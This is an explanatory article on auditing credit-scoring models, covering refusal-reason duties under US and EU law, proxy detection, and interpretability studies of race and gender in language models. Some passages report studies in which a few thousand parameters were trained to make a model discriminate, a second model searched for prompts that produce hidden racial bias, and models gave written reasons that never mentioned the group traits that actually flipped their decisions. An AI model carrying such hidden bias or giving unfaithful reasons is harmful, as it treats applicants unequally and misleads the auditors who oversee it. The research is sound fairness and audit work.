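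If an extracted model showed that asthma lowered the risk, a regulator could stop such a study or add safeguards first. This is the strongest argument for extraction in medicine, but it holds only if the method finds the dangerous rule. If a rule affects one patient in 1,000, a search of 1,000 typical patients will include about one relevant case, and averaging over all of them could hide the rule.

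## Use in credit audits

An auditor of a lender's policy may want to know why the lender refused a particular applicant, whether the policy relies on race or another protected trait, and whether the policy is sound. The auditor can usually answer the first question with a surrogate model. A model of the network's inner computation could help most with the second, because a network can combine harmless-looking entries into a stand-in for race. Soundness depends largely on facts about borrowers, which an auditor can't learn from the network alone.

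### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and cannot just say that her score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender scored. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a reason such as "length of residence" is specific enough.

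In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a circular stating that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit however complex their algorithms are. A second circular warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains. The agency did not change the section on refusal notices when it amended Regulation B in 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group.

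The duty is easiest to meet with a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Suppose the pass mark is 180 and an applicant scores 110:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to debt | 40 | 70 | 75 |
| Past defaults | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The commentary allows a comparison with either average. The applicant lost the most points on past defaults (40) compared with people who just passed, but on income relative to debt (35) compared with all applicants. The main reason therefore depends on the comparison, even with a model that anyone can read, though both answers come from points the lender used.

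A neural network doesn't assign each factor a fixed number of points, because the effect of one entry can depend on the others. Under the two-line loan rule, for example, someone who can't afford the loan and also has a past default would still be refused if only one of these problems were removed, so a tool that changes one entry at a time will find no reason for the refusal. A causal model with a variable for each ground shows that either is enough for a refusal. A surrogate can show this too, since it only has to predict how the decision responds to changes.

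*Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, a policy analysis by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, builds on tests of explanation tools that the group ran with Stanford researchers and seven technology companies. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind a refusal, even for complex models, but others did not, and no tool was best for every purpose. FinRegLab recommends that regulators specify which qualities matter in such tools.

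*Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of tools that explain a model after training. Different tools, or the same tool with different reference data, can give different reasons for the same refusal. A lender can also choose settings that hide a proxy or shift the blame to the borrower. An auditor can catch some false reasons by improving the factors named in the notice and rerunning the policy. If the decision doesn't change, the notice is at best incomplete.

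Evidence about the network's internals matters more when the input is a document than when it is a form. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements, the auditor has no input fields that show whether the model responded to the applicant's income or to the shops she uses. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but there is good evidence against relying on the answer.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open language models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial. It received every application twice, with the same applicant finances but a different neighbourhood. One version described the applicant's own neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood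 with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White ones. Mistral-7B's decisions showed almost no difference, but when it refused both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of 15 comparisons. An applicant who believed the extra reasons would try to fix problems that the model had raised only because of where she lived. The prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which few lenders would include, so these gaps may not carry over to real lending. They still show that auditing approval rates alone can miss unequal treatment.

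### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives applicants a broader right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or the court, which will decide how much she may see.

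The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A surrogate can provide that information. The phrase "actually applied" seems to require more, since a surrogate may reach the same results by a different procedure. The ruling doesn't specify how to check whether an explanation describes the procedure that was used. An extracted causal model that had passed tests on the network would fit both parts of the judgment well, because it would be short enough to understand and would describe the real procedure.

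The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers must document such systems, examine their data for bias and make their output interpretable to the lenders that use them. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these rules explicitly requires a description of the system's internal mechanism.

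Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little practical use to borrowers before December 2027. The data protection rules behind the Dun & Bradstreet ruling already apply.

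Bauer and colleagues propose accredited intermediaries that would examine a lender's model in a secure environment. They would write one report for the applicant about her own case and another for the supervisor about the model's overall behaviour and the stability of its explanations. This arrangement would suit tests of internal mechanism, because the intermediary could have access to the weights without publishing them, but it would not settle which explanation is right.

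### Proxies and intent under the 2026 rule

US law on lending has recognised two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding by a protected trait, such as race, sex or age, or by a proxy chosen to stand for it. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group, either without an adequate business reason or when a less harmful rule would work as well. A regulator can begin a disparate-impact case with approval rates, without knowing how the policy works. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the regulator can ask for a justification.

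In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The new commentary, which NCLC reproduces, still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. Courts have consistently interpreted ECOA itself as covering disparate impact, and the CFPB's rule doesn't settle whether they will continue to.

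The change makes evidence about mechanism more relevant in one respect, because a gap in approval rates no longer establishes a violation of Regulation B by itself, and a regulator has to show what the policy uses. Suppose one lender's network bases approvals on income and another's bases them on district, with the same resulting gap. Both lenders had to justify their policies under the old rule, but only the second has an obvious proxy to explain under the new one. A regulator could use an extracted model to identify that lender.

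But the regulator must also prove intent, and a network's activity is poor evidence of what people intended. A network trained to predict defaults may develop a proxy for race even if nobody at the lender wanted one. The regulator could use an extracted model to establish that the proxy exists, but would need emails, design documents or testimony to show why the lender used it. If an auditor reported the proxy and the lender kept it, that would prove the lender knew about it. This may not be enough, because US courts often distinguish between acting because of a discriminatory effect and acting in spite of it.

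Lenders also have less reason to look for such evidence. In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors described how lenders test for discrimination. They named examinations by regulators as the main reason lenders test, and one lawyer warned that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations. If a lender extracted a causal model and found a proxy, it would now have evidence against itself that no examiner had requested.

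### Finding a proxy

The lenders in the interviews usually look for proxies one input at a time. Staff ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. Some firms keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs.

An average correlation can miss a proxy that affects few people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. One employer code appears on 20 applications, 16 of them from minority applicants. The correlation between the code and minority membership is only about 0.10, but a policy that refuses everyone with that code would mostly refuse minority applicants.

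Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such cases. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, looks for the value or range of an input with the highest share of group members, and flags the input if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, measured as the ratio of how common the value is inside the group to how common it is outside. With B set at 19 and π at 0.1, the threshold is 68%, so the test flags the employer code, because the group makes up 80% of applicants with that code. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half of the applicants and about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so proxies for small groups would rarely reach it.

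This test examines only the inputs, so it may flag one that the network ignores or miss a proxy that the network builds from several unflagged inputs. Suppose that a lender has 100 renters and 100 owners in each of two districts, and that the minority consists of all the renters in North and all the owners in South. Half of the people in each district belong to the minority, as do half of the renters and half of the owners. Neither entry alone predicts who belongs to the minority, but together they identify every member. An auditor could test combinations, but a form with 30 entries has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

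Examining the network's hidden activity could shorten this search. The auditor could train a probe on that activity to detect minority membership, then remove or swap what the probe finds and see whether decisions change. A successful probe would not be enough, because affordability might also correlate with minority membership. Even a swap that changes decisions could be acting on a parasite feature, so the auditor should trace the feature back to a combination of entries on the form and edit those entries.

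Testing policies only on realistic applications can also miss bias, even in theory. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses an example in which no single woman applies for a car loan, so any single applicant who asks for one must be a man. The paper proves that, whenever the background facts allow a proxy, two policies can agree on every possible applicant although only one is biased by the paper's definition. To tell them apart, an auditor has to test impossible applicants or look inside the policies.

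Differences in attribution scores between groups are weaker evidence of proxies. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model trained only on financial variables looks fair by the usual measures, even though the variables' attribution scores differ between men and women. It concludes that information about gender leaks into the model's decisions. But if men and women have different credit limits, the scores would differ even for a model that applied the same sensible rule to everyone.

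### Race and gender inside language models

Research on the internal mechanisms of real credit models is scarce. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), an overview of methods for finance by two Barclays analysts, matches credit scoring with attribution scores, decision trees and counterfactual tests. It acknowledges that financial firms have not widely adopted methods that examine a network's mechanisms. Most experiments use language models on invented credit applications.

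*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024), an early attempt, studies compliance monitoring rather than loan decisions. The researchers asked GPT-2 small whether short descriptions violated fair-lending law. In one type of description, a man with a credit score of 600 qualified for $80,000, while a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualified for $40,000. In the other type, both applicants were men. The researchers copied activity from runs on the first type into runs on the second, a method called activation patching, and identified several attention heads that pushed the answer towards "yes".

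The result gives little evidence about how a model recognises discrimination. There were only four pairs of descriptions, and GPT-2 barely distinguished between the two descriptions in each pair. On average, it favoured "yes" by odds of about 1.09 to 1 for the first kind and "no" by about 1.12 to 1 for the second. The descriptions in each pair also differed only in whether one applicant was a woman. The heads might therefore respond to a woman's name near the word "gender", without comparing the loans. A third description, in which the woman had the higher score and got the larger loan, would help to test this.

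Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names. It decided differently in only 22 pairs, so an audit that examined only its decisions would find no bias.

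Tripathy and Buckmann then calculated the average difference in the network's activity between the two sets of names, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to runs on White applicants the network had approved. At some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The opposite change to approved Black applicants had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, the pattern was reversed. The researchers conclude that auditing outputs is not enough and suggest that regulators require such tests.

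The experiment shows that activity associated with race can control the decision, but not that it normally does. The average difference between racial groups was only about 1% of the size of the activity, so multiplying it by 40 produced a far larger change than any name does. For comparison, the researchers tested differences between names from the same racial group. These had much less effect, but they were also smaller, so the same multiplier changed the activity less. A regulator who failed a lender on this test might penalise a policy that treats applicants equally.

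The hidden signal may still be a security risk. Training fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters was enough to make it discriminate. In another test, a second language model searched for instructions that would produce bias without mentioning race. With the most effective ones, the approval rate was 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. Those instructions told the model to consider names and regional markers, so an examiner could have found the problem by reading them.

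Removing information about race gives better evidence that a model uses it. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to small models that made university admission and hiring decisions. They trained the swap to have the same effect as changing the applicant's name. In Gemma 2B, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring. They then replaced the activity representing race with its average over all applicants. The acceptance rates for admissions changed as follows:

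| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| After | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |

The differences became smaller, although White applicants now had the lowest rate. The researchers' measure of bias, which compares decisions on identical qualifications, fell by 58% for admissions and 38% for hiring. The correction from admissions also worked on hiring. But when the researchers presented the same applicant details as a bulleted list, the correction cut the average acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. A lender that changed the layout of its prompt could therefore invalidate an audit of this kind.

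Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a correction that worked in more settings. They looked for directions in the activity that separate applicants by race and by gender, and moved every applicant to the midpoint of each:

new activity = activity − (position − midpoint) × direction

If typically Black and White names had average positions of 1 and 3 on the race direction, every applicant would move to 2. The researchers made this change at every layer and every word, while Nguyen and Tan intervened at only one layer.

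Researchers had language models screen real résumés with the names changed. Instructions against bias worked in simple prompts, but when the researchers added details such as a company's description of its culture, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The correction reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every case, even when the models could infer race only from a college. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning, including in 63 cases where changing the applicant's apparent group had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

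A lender might hesitate to use either correction because building one requires examples labelled by race. The lenders whom Black and colleagues interviewed tend to avoid using demographic data in model development because they fear that it counts as disparate treatment, and many keep such data from the people who build their models. An auditor could still use the same technique as a test by removing the race direction from a copy of the policy and counting how many decisions change.

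### Checking that a credit model is sound

US banks relied on guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, for checking their models until banking regulators replaced it in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which covers a model's development, validation and monitoring, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

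The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank that scores applications with a conventional neural network but not one that asks a language model to judge them, although the language model is probably harder to check. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it, so a bank that replaced its network with a two-line rule might no longer have a "model" to validate.

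Validation has two main parts. One is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. This requires repayment records, and an extracted model adds little. The other is evaluating conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. An extracted model of the network's inner computation could help here. For example, if it showed that the network had memorised a debt ceiling for each income band, a validator would know to test applicants with unusually high incomes.

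The known procedures for extracting a policy's world model don't work on a network whose only input is a loan form, so a validator can't use them to find the policy's assumptions about borrowers. The validator can instead apply the policy to records from an earlier recession. If the policy approves many people who later defaulted, it is unsound for those conditions, whatever its internal mechanism.

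### The case for simple scores

Many credit decisions use tables of well-defined entries, where the general argument for interpretable models is strongest. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk from such data less accurately than established methods do. For a lender with an ordinary application form, a language model may therefore be less accurate and harder to audit.

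A scorecard, or a model that adds up a readable curve for each factor, makes all three audit questions easier to answer. The lender can derive the reasons for a refusal from the points. A validator can check directly that more debt never raises the score. An additive score also can't treat North renters and South owners as one group, because it gives points for district and for housing separately. Several weak proxies can still add up to discrimination, so the auditor has to examine the total score as well as each factor.

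The main argument against simple scores is that complex models may serve some borrowers better. Bauer and colleagues argue that machine learning can help lenders use more detailed data to extend credit to people with short credit histories, and that lenders who simplify their models to avoid disclosure duties may exclude these borrowers. This concern is serious where the extra data are transactions or documents, but weaker when a complex model and a scorecard use the same few entries and predict almost equally well.

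A regulator could ask the lender to measure the difference in accuracy. The regulator would need to decide in advance how large a gain justifies a model that is harder to read, because lenders can treat even tiny gains as important. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that modelling teams would treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful when someone proposed a fairer model. Another said that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% through ordinary ageing before they retrain it. A lender that accepts that much loss from ageing would find it hard to argue that a smaller loss from using a scorecard is unacceptable.
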